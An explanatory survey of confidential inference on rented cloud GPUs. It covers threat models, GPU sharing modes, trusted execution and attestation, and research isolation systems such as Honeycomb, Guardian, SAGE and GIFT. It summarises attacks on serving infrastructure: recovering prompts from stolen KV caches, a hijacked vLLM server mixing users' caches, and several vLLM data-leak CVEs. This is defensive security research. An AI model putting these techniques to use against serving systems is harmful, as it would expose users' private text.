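# Isolating confidential machine learning inference on cloud GPUs: software, trusted hardware and secure computation

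## What a rented GPU exposes, and to whom

Machine learning inference means running a trained model on new input, for example to answer a user's question. Large language models require so much arithmetic that companies run them on graphics processing units (GPUs), and many companies rent those GPUs from a cloud provider. Renting puts both the users' prompts and replies and the model's weights on the provider's machines. The weights are the billions of numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model.

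Disk and network encryption protect user data and model weights in storage and in transit, but not during computation, because the processor has to multiply the actual numbers. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, state that the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. They judged homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, too immature for AI inference at scale. Confidential inference means running a model so that the prompt, the output and, if the model's owner wants, the weights stay hidden from whoever runs the machine.

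A rented GPU involves three parties. The data owner sends prompts, the model owner holds the weights, and the infrastructure provider runs the hardware. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes why they distrust one another. The model owner fears that an administrator will copy the weights. The data owner fears that the provider will read the data during execution and that the model owner will misuse it. The provider fears that a customer's workload may carry malicious code that tries to break out onto the host.

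A system can hide the user's data without hiding the model's weights, or the reverse. The company that owns the model often also serves it, as the research systems *SpliTEE* (2026) and *Cachemir* (2026) assume. That company already has the weights, so only the user's text needs to be hidden from it. A model owner who rents GPUs from a cloud usually needs to protect both.

### The path of one prompt

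In a service with no special protection, the user's device encrypts the prompt with TLS, the protocol behind https, so anyone tapping the network gets only ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two places where that encryption can end. Either the provider decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the model, or the client encrypts it to a key that exists only inside a protected program. An unprotected service has no such program, so the provider's own software must decrypt the prompt, and it may do so some way before the prompt reaches the model server. For this reason, Cohere, which sells language models, places the load balancer, the orchestration layer and the operators' tools outside the protected boundary described in its *Security Model* documentation.

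The request next reaches the serving software, a program on the CPU that groups requests into batches and schedules the work. It parses the request and inserts the text into a chat template, the fixed wording that marks who is speaking. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens, the numbered word fragments that the model takes as input. Each step can leave another copy of the prompt. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) planted a random identifier in each prompt and searched for it afterwards. They recovered prompts after inference had finished because several plaintext versions remained in memory that the program had not cleared. Wiping the memory reduced what was left but did not eliminate it, and some of the surrounding applications also kept prompts on disk in plaintext. These were consumer programs that people run on their own computers, so the finding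 applies to data centres only by analogy, although cloud servers do the same parsing and tokenizing.

The weights follow a similar path when the service starts. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) point out in *Mind the Trust Gap* that the CPU process running the server handles the plaintext, the tokenization and the weights. Protecting only the GPU would leave all three exposed.

The server does the arithmetic by launching GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (Xing, Qiao et al., 2025) describes the launch steps in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The CUDA runtime divides the kernel into blocks of threads. The driver, the software the CPU uses to control the GPU, transfers the kernel and its data. A scheduler on the chip then hands the blocks to the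 processing cores. Whoever controls the driver can therefore choose what runs on the GPU and on which data.

Kernels and data travel over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's security design, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) treat this link as open to snooping and tampering. They cite researchers who reconstructed deep learning models from traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. Once the data reaches the GPU, it has to be in plaintext for the GPU to compute on it. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. GPU memory also holds the activations, the intermediate results for the current prompt.

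The KV cache also lies there, and is the least obvious place to look for a user's text. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the server stores a key vector and a value vector for every past token in every layer. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that services usually encrypt the user's connection but almost always process the cache, move it between machines and store it in plaintext, because a cache can run to gigabytes and encrypting it would slow replies too much.

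Anyone who has both the cache and the model's weights can recover the text. In the first layer, the value vector is $v = xW$, where $x$ is the vector that stands for the token and $W$ is a matrix of weights. If $W$ is square and invertible, the attacker computes $x = vW^{-1}$ and looks up the token. Newer models such as Llama 3 use matrices that are not square, so this inversion doesn't work, and Luo and colleagues guess the tokens instead. They feed a candidate token to their own copy of the model, compare the resulting cache entry with the stolen one, keep the token that matches and move to the next position. They try the most likely tokens first and stop when one candidate stands out from its batch, so they rarely have to search the whole vocabulary. A provider that serves its own model or an open one already has the weights.

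The output returns by the same route, crossing PCIe to the CPU, where the serving software turns tokens into text, perhaps logs them, and encrypts the result for the user.

### Five adversaries

How much of this an attacker can read depends on how much of the machine the attacker controls. That gives a ladder with five rungs:

1. Another tenant on the same GPU. This is a paying customer who runs kernels on a chip that also serves somebody else, with no privileges on the host.
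2. A compromised serving framework. The attacker has exploited a bug in the software that handles everyone's requests and now gives it orders.
3. The host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or an administrator. Any of these can read ordinary CPU memory and instruct devices to copy out GPU memory.
4. A person with physical access, who can put a probe on the PCIe link, chill memory chips to read them after a power cut, or carry the GPU away.
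5. The hardware maker, which designs the chip, writes its firmware and issues the keys that vouch for both.

The serving framework is a risk because it is so large. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, counted 146,000 lines of code and 31 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in vLLM, a popular serving program. PyTorch, the library underneath much of this software, had 2.4 million lines and 18 vulnerabilities, while TensorFlow had 1.9 million and 439. These counts depend partly on how hard people have looked, so they are a poor way to rank the projects, but they do show that exploitable bugs are routine. Data can also leak without an attacker. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug let some users see other users' chat titles and histories.

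One possible attacker is the administrator. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study from ETH Zurich, gives the example of someone stealing health records that a cloud-hosted model processes for insurance. Shi and colleagues imagine an administrator who collects users' data for training. Gu and colleagues add that someone who controls the host can replace the GPU's firmware, or detach the GPU from one virtual machine and give it to another.

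Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA's design should withstand physical attacks such as bus snooping and removal of the GPU. They exclude opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Biderman and colleagues take seriously the threat from people inside the data centre, because its operator may be a third party in another country.

Those same researchers trust the chip makers and their firmware outright, as designs built on protected hardware generally do. That is a large assumption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the risks that an attacker alters a vendor's source code or tampers with hardware before it reaches the data centre. Outsiders would struggle to notice either attack because, as Gu and colleagues complain, most of the NVIDIA components involved are closed.

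A defence against a more powerful attacker does not necessarily stop weaker ones. Running the whole serving program inside protected hardware shuts out the administrator, but a bug in the program can still show one user's text to another, and NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things its architecture does not cover. By contrast, the basic version of GIFT, built by Shi and colleagues, confines a compromised serving framework but trusts the operating system and hypervisor. None of these designs guarantees availability, since whoever runs the machine can always turn it off.

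### Ways to share a GPU

The lowest rung exists only because operators put several tenants on one chip. Microsoft describes one whole GPU per workload as the traditional model on its Kubernetes service (Kubernetes is software that assigns programs to machines in a cluster), and says this model is simple and isolates workloads strongly. It also wastes capacity. Xing and colleagues cite utilization as low as 10% for inference, and small models often cannot fill a large GPU. NVIDIA offers four ways to share a GPU.

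| Mode | Computing | Memory | A fatal fault in one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The whole GPU, in turns | One common pool, no limit per tenant | Accounts differ |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Kernels from several programs at once | Separate address spaces in a common pool, optional caps | Hits every program on that GPU |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Up to seven slices, each with its own cores | A separate share for each slice | Stays within the slice |
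| Virtual GPU | Turns, or a MIG slice for each virtual machine | A fixed share for each virtual machine | Stays within the virtual machine |

The vendors' documents contradict each other on how well time-slicing isolates jobs that share a GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) states that it provides no memory or fault isolation. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* states that it provides software isolation of address spaces and errors, and warns only that it does not limit how much memory each job uses. The claims about memory are probably compatible, because one job cannot directly address another's data but can use up the memory they share. The claims about faults conflict, and a cautious tenant would assume there is no fault isolation.

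MPS provides weaker isolation between tenants. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each program has its own GPU address space, but a fatal fault in one affects every program on that GPU, and the service accepts no new ones until all of them have exited. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) say this is why operators hesitate to use MPS in clusters with many tenants. By default, MPS accepts only programs that belong to a single user. A multi-user setting removes both this restriction and the isolation between users.

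MIG divides the GPU hardware into partitions, each with its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths through the memory system, so a busy neighbour cannot slow a partition down. Microsoft recommends MIG for production. With virtual GPUs, a manager in the hypervisor gives each virtual machine what looks like its own GPU, with memory that stays reserved until the operator removes the device. NVIDIA claims strong hardware isolation of memory and faults even when virtual GPUs take turns, a much stronger guarantee than time-slicing offers in Kubernetes. Partitioning may not stop a neighbour from inferring secrets through timing or contention, and researchers have attacked MIG this way.

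### Protected processors and attestation

All these sharing modes depend on the host. To protect themselves from the host, tenants need a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator. The program or virtual machine inside a TEE is called an enclave. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, and a smaller one is easier to check.

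In a confidential virtual machine, the enclave is the entire virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues explain that each machine gets its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the memory controller uses to encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor can still schedule the machine, but can read only ciphertext from its memory.

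A network card is not allowed to access a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts its data and copies it to a buffer outside that memory, where the card can fetch it. This works for a disk, which only stores the data, but a GPU has to compute on it, so the protection must extend to the GPU as well. The confidential mode of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips does this, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial service that works this way.

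A remote user cannot see any of it, and attestation fills the gap. In the procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out:

- The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it loads.
- It signs the hash with a key that traces back to the hardware's own root of trust. The signed document also carries a fresh public key, whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
- The remote party verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.
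- If both are right, that party encrypts its secret to the fresh public key. A user sends a prompt this way. A model owner's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

A valid signature shows which software is running, but not whether that software is harmless. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the compiled program matches it, because whoever built the program could have added a back door. Biderman and colleagues faced a version of this problem because their private chat prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with closed-source virtual machine code. They concede that its users still had to trust Azure.

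### Two meanings of partitioning, and four approaches

"Software partitioning" can mean dividing a GPU among tenants, which protects customers from each other but not from the operator. It can also mean dividing a model between a trusted processor and an untrusted one, which is a defence against the operator. In *SpliTEE*, for example, the GPU computes correctly, but the service provider can see everything that reaches it, so the system must disguise whatever leaves the trusted processor.

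Four approaches to confidential inference are in play:

- Software isolation places a small trusted program in control of the GPU, to decide which kernels may run and on whose data.
- Split inference keeps the sensitive part of the model in a CPU enclave and sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU.
- Trusted hardware uses a GPU with a confidential mode, so that one protected zone spans the confidential virtual machine and the GPU.
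- Secure computation uses cryptography to compute on data that the server never decrypts. The protection in *Cachemir* rests on an encryption scheme called CKKS, which takes the server's chip maker out of the trusted computing base.

A system labeled "software" may still rely on special hardware. Gu and colleagues class SAGE, a 2023 design, as a software approach, although it uses Intel's SGX enclaves to verify what the GPU is doing. Shi and colleagues built GIFT in two versions. The plain version needs only an honest operating system and hypervisor. GIFT-CC drops that assumption by running on a protected CPU with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.

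## Software isolation by checking GPU programs before they run

Software isolation uses the GPUs that data centres already own. Most designs for a protected GPU change the chip, the CPU or the bus between them, and Mai, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Honeycomb* (2023) that such changes take a long time to reach production. They propose a program that inspects each GPU kernel and lets it run only after proving that none of its threads will access somebody else's memory.

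Wu, Tian and Kim (2023) point out in *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* that developers can also update a software check as soon as a new attack appears, whereas a flaw in a hardware design is likely to stay until the next product. A check at load time adds no overhead while the kernel runs. If every program on a GPU has passed the same inspection, programs that distrust each other can run side by side and exchange data without encrypting it. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) add in *SAGE* that hardware enclaves on ordinary processors took over a decade to come into wide use, and that attackers have extracted the secret keys that makers embed in chips.

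The argument about lead times has weakened since 2023 because NVIDIA's confidential mode has reached the market. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a working system that encrypts all data sent between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs. The argument still holds for older GPUs that lack this mode and for flaws found after a chip has shipped.

### How Honeycomb decides what may run

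Each application in Honeycomb runs in its own confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. To use the GPU, the developer supplies the compiled kernel together with a list of preconditions, which are limits on the arguments that the application will pass at launch. A program called the validator reads the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler, whose toolchain for the test card runs to about two million lines. The validator reconstructs the kernel's branches and data flow and writes the address in every memory instruction as a formula. A kernel passes if it meets three invariants:

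- It never reads a register that it has not first set.
- Every memory access stays inside a region where the rules allow it.
- Execution begins at the designated entry point, and every jump lands at the start of a known block of the kernel's own code.

Mai and colleagues work through a kernel that fills an array with a single value. It launches 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number. Thread $t$ of block $g$ writes to

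$$\text{address} = \text{base} + 4 \times (256g + t)$$

where the base is the start of the array. Since $g$ is at most 127 and $t$ at most 255, the furthest write starts $4 \times 32{,}767 = 131{,}068$ bytes past the base. The validator cannot know the base in advance, because the application supplies it at launch. So it proves a conditional claim: the kernel is safe as long as the base lies more than 131,076 bytes below the top of the region that the application may write to. (This is a few bytes stricter than the arithmetic requires.) At launch, Honeycomb compares the real base with that limit and refuses the launch if there is too little room.

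The kernel also contains a test that stops threads from writing past the array's stated length. The validator does not track which branch each thread takes, so it ignores this test and assumes that all 32,768 threads write. The analysis can multiply only by constants, but the kernel loads the block size of 256 from memory while running. Honeycomb accepts the block size as a constant because no application kernel can change that memory and a precondition fixes the value.

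This arithmetic does not work for some kernels. If a kernel writes to `a[b[i]]`, the address depends on the contents of `b`, so the developer has to add a check that runs on the GPU. A theorem prover could settle more cases at load time, but Z3, a widely used one, would add about 525,000 lines of code to the trusted computing base, compared with 12,299 for the validator.

Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026) write in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* that GPU programs are prone to memory bugs that evade static analysis, which examines code without running it. This is compatible with the use of static analysis in Honeycomb, which Kozyrakis also helped design. A bug-finding tool lets through any error it overlooks, while Honeycomb rejects any memory access it cannot prove safe. The drawback is that Honeycomb also rejects some harmless kernels, which their developers must then rewrite.

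### Four memory regions and two monitors

Honeycomb divides each application's GPU address space into four regions.

| Region | What lies there | What the application's kernels may do |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Buffers for sending data to other enclaves; the random numbers behind encryption keys | Nothing |
| Read-only | Kernel code, launch arguments, data received from other enclaves | Read |
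| Read-write | Register values that overflow into memory | Save and reload those values only |
| Private | The application's own data | Read and write |

Validation would achieve little if an application could launch an unvalidated kernel, or if the GPU driver could map one application's memory into another's. Two security monitors prevent both. One runs inside the application's virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest operating system. It passes each new kernel to the validator, checks the actual arguments against the preconditions, and only then puts the launch in the GPU's command queue. The other runs beneath the GPU driver, in a separate virtual machine that holds the GPU. It intercepts the driver's commands, records which application owns each page of GPU memory, and prevents the driver from giving the same private page to two applications. With both monitors, users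 no longer have to trust the operating system or the driver.

AMD publishes no specification for starting up the test card, so the researchers recorded a normal start-up and studied the driver's source code to work out which steps to allow. In the process, they found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers confirmed and fixed.

The same rules let enclaves exchange data quickly. Mai and colleagues say that in other protected GPU designs, an enclave has to encrypt its data and send it to another enclave through the CPU's memory. Honeycomb instead maps one buffer into the sender's protected region and the receiver's read-only region. The sender calls a trusted routine that copies plaintext into the buffer, where no application's kernel can alter it. Transfers peaked at about 233 GB/s, against about 411 MB/s through an encrypted buffer on the host. In a two-stage image pipeline,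 one 4K frame took 679 microseconds instead of 18,579, and computation accounted for 617 of the 679.

### What the checks cost

Mai and colleagues ran 23 applications with Honeycomb on an AMD RX6900XT with 16 GB of memory. Running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on the ordinary AMD software. Honeycomb's replacement driver is simpler and sometimes faster. Inference with BERT, a language model that classifies and analyses text, was 2% slower, and fine-tuning GPT-2 with the NanoGPT code showed no slowdown. These models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which the validator can prove safe without checks at run time. Inference with BERT and with the image classifier ResNet18 needed no run-time checks.

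The overhead comes mainly from launching kernels and encrypting copies. Launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13, which slows programs made of many tiny kernels. Encryption cut the peak speed of copies between CPU and GPU from 10.6 to 2.2 GB/s because a single CPU core did the encrypting. As a result, a graph-search program that copied 400 bytes back and forth 108,000 times ran 42% slower. Validating all 73 kernels in the NanoGPT run took 162 milliseconds and happened only once, at load time.

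BERT has 110 million parameters and GPT-2 has 124 million, while the language models that companies now rent GPUs to serve have billions. The proofs should still work for these larger models, since they also consist mostly of matrix multiplications. The measured 2% overhead may change, because large models run on many GPUs and the prototype used only one.

Validation also requires work from developers. The NanoGPT run needed 1,529 preconditions and 44 run-time checks, nearly all for sorting routines that look up addresses in memory. A script wrote many of the preconditions. Getting PyTorch to load the validated kernels was harder, and the researchers eventually patched the GPU runtime beneath it.

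Honeycomb's trusted computing base is 82,738 lines of code, about 18 times smaller than the 1.5 million lines of the Linux kernel with AMD's driver. Counting AMD's user-space GPU software, which an ordinary application also has to trust, would raise the ratio to about 23. These ratios compare Honeycomb with an unprotected machine, so they do not show that it is smaller than other protected designs. Wu and colleagues count about 3,800 lines in the trusted base of their system, GEVisor.

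### What Honeycomb takes for granted

Honeycomb aims to stop another tenant, a hostile operating system or administrator, and a person who taps the PCIe link. Several assumptions support that claim:

- The CPU's enclave technology, here SEV-SNP, works as AMD describes.
- Commands reach the real GPU by a path that nobody can tamper with, through either a secure bus or a controlled start-up sequence backed by tamper detection.
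- Nobody can read or alter the GPU's own memory.
- Side channels, which leak information through timing or power use, are out of scope.

The prototype did not fully meet the first of these. The researchers had not yet enabled SEV-SNP for the virtual machine that holds the GPU and its driver, because passing the GPU into a protected virtual machine caused complications. The performance figures therefore come from a system without that protection.

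Honeycomb keeps data in GPU memory in plaintext. Mai and colleagues justify this by noting that modern GPUs usually place memory in the same package as the processor, where it is hard to probe. That is true of large data-centre GPUs with stacked memory, but it is doubtful for the RX6900XT they used, which is a gaming card. Gaming cards generally carry memory as separate chips on the circuit board, so someone with physical access could try to read data off the wires between those chips and the processor. Honeycomb would still defend against software attackers on such a card, but defending against physical ones would require a GPU with memory inside the package.

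### Fencing every memory access

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each kernel so that it cannot reach outside its tenant's memory, whatever address it computes. The kernel therefore doesn't have to be proved safe first. Guardian rewrites PTX, the intermediate code that NVIDIA's compiler embeds in programs and libraries, so it doesn't need the source code.

Guardian gives each tenant one continuous share of GPU memory whose size is a power of two. Before every load and store, it inserts two bitwise instructions:

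$$\text{fenced address} = (\text{address} \;\text{AND}\; \text{mask}) \;\text{OR}\; \text{base}$$

Suppose a tenant's 16 MB share starts at 0x7fa2d0000000. The mask is then 0xFFFFFF, which keeps only the last six hexadecimal digits of an address. If the kernel tries to write to 0x7fa2c1234567, in a neighbour's share, ANDing the address with the mask leaves 0x234567. ORing that with the start address gives 0x7fa2d0234567, which is in the tenant's own share. A faulty or malicious kernel can corrupt only its own tenant's data.

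The two instructions take about 8 clock cycles, against 220 to 350 for a read from the GPU's main memory. An explicit comparison with the upper and lower bounds takes about 80 cycles. Neural networks protected that way took 1.7 times as long to run as unprotected ones. The bitwise version had an average overhead of 9%, much of it from intercepting calls to the GPU rather than from the fence. Tenants have no direct access to the GPU, and a trusted process called the GPU manager launches kernels and copies data for them.

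Guardian was 4.84% slower than MPS but, unlike MPS, it prevents one tenant's illegal access from crashing the others. It was 23% faster on average than time-slicing because the tenants' kernels could overlap. The test programs were mostly image-recognition networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, so these figures are weak evidence of Guardian's speed on large language models.

Guardian protects a tenant from its neighbours but not from the operator, because the GPU manager runs on a host whose administrator can read everything. Pavlidakis and colleagues also leave out side channels and physical access. The fence also leaves a gap against other tenants. It covers the GPU's main memory and each thread's local memory, but not several less common kinds, such as memory shared with the CPU, on the grounds that machine learning frameworks rarely use them. An attacker can write kernels that do use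 them, so the GPU manager would have to reject any such kernel.

A driver patch may fix the crashes with less overhead than Guardian. Xing and colleagues blame the missing fault isolation in MPS on NVIDIA's software more than its hardware, and *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) supports this view. It changed an open-source part of NVIDIA's driver and, on both an A6000 and an H100, contained every memory fault that a user's program could trigger and that would otherwise have spread to other programs. Since MPS already separates address spaces, such a patch could provide much of what Guardian does without adding instructions to every kernel.

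### Errors inside a single program

Guardian treats a tenant's whole share of memory as one unit, so it does not detect when a program overruns one of its own buffers. This is a problem for a language model server that holds many users' data in one process, the case that Shi and colleagues built GIFT for. Protecting such a server requires bounds for each buffer, which recent work on GPU memory safety provides.

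The standard tool today is Compute Sanitizer, a debugger from NVIDIA. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 small programs, each with one deliberate error. In 134 of them, the error had a visible effect on an unprotected GPU, such as overwriting a neighbouring value. The sanitizer's main memory checker caught 18 of the 144 errors it could apply to. It missed nearly all the cases where a program jumped from one valid buffer into another, the pattern an attacker would want.

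*CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does better on unmodified NVIDIA GPUs. Its compiler tool stores each buffer's bounds next to its data and puts a tag in the pointer, so that each access can find the bounds and detect memory the program has already released. Across 44 programs, including Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it slowed execution by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, 2025) lowers the slowdown to 2.3% by adding a small cache for bounds to the chip, but only in simulation. Using that design would mean waiting for new hardware, which the software approach avoids.

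Like Honeycomb, *KernelArmor* (2026) relies on proof before execution. It uses AI agents to prove that existing CUDA kernels are memory-safe and thread-safe under explicit contracts, which play much the same role as Honeycomb's preconditions. KernelArmor is meant to show that a developer's own kernel is correct, whereas Honeycomb has to assume that the developer may be hostile, and its monitors enforce the preconditions at every launch.

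### Timing a checksum

SAGE, by Ivanov and colleagues, provides attestation without relying on a key built into the chip. It uses timing measurements to check that an NVIDIA A100, which has no confidential mode, is running only the user's kernel, even when an attacker controls the operating system.

A verifier runs on the same machine in an enclave protected by SGX, Intel's technology for shielding a single program. It sends a random challenge to a small program on the GPU, which must compute a checksum over its own code in an order that depends on the challenge. The program occupies every processing core and every register. An attacker who has altered the code needs extra time to produce the right checksum, for instance to redirect each read to a clean copy. If the right answer arrives on time, the verifier accepts the code as intact. The verifier and the GPU program then agree on an encryption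 key, using the checksum as a short-lived secret, and the GPU program checks the user's kernel before launching it.

The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the detection threshold at 0.4964 seconds. With a single idle instruction added to the loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just above the threshold. However, this version leaves out self-modifying code, which the design needs to stop an attacker from running an altered program while computing the checksum over an original copy. Adding self-modifying code cut the GPU's utilization to 75%, leaving idle capacity that an attacker could use to hide work. Another variant restored full utilization, but the verifier then needed about 39 minutes to check the answer on the Intel server. Ivanov and colleagues consider that impractical and suggest that NVIDIA, which knows how its chips work, could do better.

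SAGE can stop malicious software with full administrator rights, but it relies on honest hardware. The verifier needs the exact GPU model and clock speed, because a faster chip could finish a tampered checksum in time. Ivanov and colleagues consider this reasonable if the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the machine. But a dishonest provider could swap the GPU, so SAGE does not protect users from the party many of them worry about most. Users also cannot share a GPU, because an attacker's kernel could run in any part that the user's kernel does not fill. Ivanov and colleagues think SAGE is best used as a second line of defence alongside hardware attestation, because the guarantee then holds as long as either method is sound.

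*ShadowScope* (2025) is a later attempt to confirm that the right kernel ran, this time using the GPU's performance counters. Its stronger version needs a dedicated validator on the chip.

### Smaller trusted software, and what is in use

Two other systems build GPU enclaves in software without checking GPU programs. GEVisor places a very small hypervisor with formally proven security properties between the operating system and an NVIDIA GPU. It uses page tables to keep the untrusted driver away from the data, and skips encryption on the PCIe link to save time. Deep learning ran 13.1% slower under GEVisor. The system protects against a compromised operating system but not against physical attackers, whom Wu and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

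*CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses TrustZone, the enclave technology in ARM processors, and gives each GPU or other accelerator its own miniature operating system, so that a compromise of one does not spread to the rest. This added less than 7.1% to computing time. Several enclaves can share a GPU, but CRONUS relies on the GPU's own mechanisms, such as MIG, to isolate them from one another.

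Honeycomb, Guardian, SAGE, GEVisor and CRONUS are all research prototypes, and no cloud provider is known to offer a service built on any of them. One obstacle is that each depends closely on particular hardware. Honeycomb's validator can check machine code for only one generation of AMD GPUs. An NVIDIA version would have to decode instructions that NVIDIA barely documents. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the instruction format themselves to build SAGE. The memory checker Compute Sanitizer is widely used, but developers run it to find bugs before release, not to isolate tenants from one another in production.

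## Software isolation between users of one language model server

A company that rents a whole GPU shares the chip with no other company, but its own server can still leak one customer's text to another. At each step, a language model server such as vLLM combines the numbers for many requests into one matrix and launches a single GPU kernel on all of them. This batching saves money because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, and reading them once for fifty users takes about as long as reading them for one. Running a separate process for each user would isolate them, but it would lose that saving and fill the GPU's memory with copies of the weights.

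A language model server holds many users' data in one process. Honeycomb and Guardian treat that process as a single tenant, so they don't isolate its users from each other. Bounds checks on each buffer don't help either when two users' rows are in the same buffer.

### How users' data gets mixed

Ordinary bugs can leak data between users. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes one in a vLLM kernel that applies an activation function, a simple step between matrix multiplications. Each block of threads calculated its position in the batch by multiplying its own number by the length of a row. When the product overflowed its integer type, the block read another user's input, and a request could receive part or all of another user's result. vLLM fixed the bug in version 0.27.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), from a database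 of open-source software flaws, rates its severity 5.3 out of 10 and lists releases back to 0.1.0 as affected because the change that introduced the bug is unknown.

A different vLLM kernel, which expands compressed weights, sometimes processed only part of its data. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026), the rest of the output kept whatever the GPU's memory had held before, possibly including other users' data. vLLM can save the KV cache of one prompt and reuse it for later prompts that begin the same way, finding the saved copy by the prompt's hash. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* warns that an attacker could craft a prompt whose hash collides with someone else's, so that the server reuses a cache built from different text. The ChatGPT leak of 2023 also came from a bug in an open-source library. OpenAI found that, besides chat titles, the leak may have revealed payment details for 1.2%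 of the paying subscribers who used ChatGPT in one nine-hour window.

It can be hard to tell whether a server has leaked data. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* covers a disputed claim that vLLM's KV cache code used uninitialised memory. One objection is that vLLM groups requests by arrival time, and the kernels used for different groupings can give slightly different results. An odd reply is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

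An attacker who controls the server can mix users' data on purpose. Shi and colleagues used a known vulnerability in an old version of vLLM to take over a test server and make it reuse the first request's KV cache for every other request. When two simulated users introduced themselves at the same moment as Alice and Bob, the server greeted both as Alice. The attack ran only legitimate kernels and changed only which memory they read, so a list of approved kernels would not have stopped it.

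### Hiding the text from the serving software

GIFT, the defence that Shi and colleagues built, uses information flow tracking, a technique that labels data with its origin and follows the labels through a computation. Applying it to the serving software itself would be hard. vLLM mixes Python with C++, loads 244 libraries and took in 7,500 code changes in a year. But this software mostly decides what runs when and where the data goes, and it can do both without reading the text. GIFT therefore gives it only ciphertext and puts a small trusted program, the monitor, between it and the GPUs. The monitor is 5,600 lines of Rust and runs in its own virtual machine. It handles a request as follows:

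1. Before the service opens, the monitor loads the weights, labels them as model parameters, and registers every kernel that the model needs. It will refuse to launch any other.
2. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with a key that only the user and the monitor hold.
3. The serving software queues and batches the encrypted tokens as usual. To run a kernel, it sends the monitor a request that names the owner of each input.
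4. The monitor decrypts each input with the named owner's key. If the serving software names the wrong person, decryption fails and nobody's text leaks.
5. The monitor checks the kernel's flow rule, which describes how data moves from its inputs to its outputs. If the launch would mix two users' data, the monitor refuses it. Otherwise it launches the kernel and records who owns the output.
6. The monitor encrypts each new token with its owner's key before passing it back.

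The user's device or the monitor encrypts each token separately, because the serving software has to append new tokens and cut long prompts into chunks. It adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, since identical ciphertexts for identical tokens would reveal patterns in the text. A special ciphertext marks the end of a reply so that the serving software can stop there. The serving software cannot read the tokens, but it can still count them in each prompt and reply.

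### A batch of two users

Suppose Alice and Bob are in the same batch, and the model represents each user's current token as a row of 4,096 numbers. One user's data tends to lie together in memory, so the monitor records an owner for each segment instead of each number. Row 0 belongs to Alice, row 1 to Bob, and each block of the KV cache to one or the other.

One example is a kernel that adds a bias vector, which is part of the model's weights, to each of two rows of 4,096 numbers and sets negative results to zero. Conventional tracking would follow seven instructions for every number, or $7 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 = 57{,}344$ operations. GIFT needs $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$ operations. It confirms once that the bias vector belongs to the model, then looks up the owner of each input row and gives the corresponding output row the same owner.

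If an attacker has taken over the serving software, the monitor might receive these four requests:

| Requested launch | What the monitor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the bias vector to both rows | Each output row combines one user's data with weights | Runs; row 0 stays Alice's and row 1 stays Bob's |
| Add a saved copy of the rows, stored in the opposite order | Output row 0 would combine Alice's data with Bob's | Refused |
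| Compute attention for Bob's row using Alice's KV blocks | Bob's output would depend on Alice's conversation | Refused |
| Copy Alice's KV blocks elsewhere, then export the copy | The copy still belongs to Alice | Runs; the attacker gets data encrypted with Alice's key |

The third request is the attack in which the model greeted Bob as Alice. To catch it, the monitor has to determine which KV blocks the attention kernel will read. The kernel looks these up in a table in GPU memory, and the monitor keeps its own copy of that table. The monitor also follows data through a sequence of kernels because an attacker might move the data several times before trying to extract it, as the fourth request shows.

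GIFT also refuses any read from memory that has no recorded owner, and deletes the records when the server releases a buffer. This prevents one request from reading data that an earlier one left behind.

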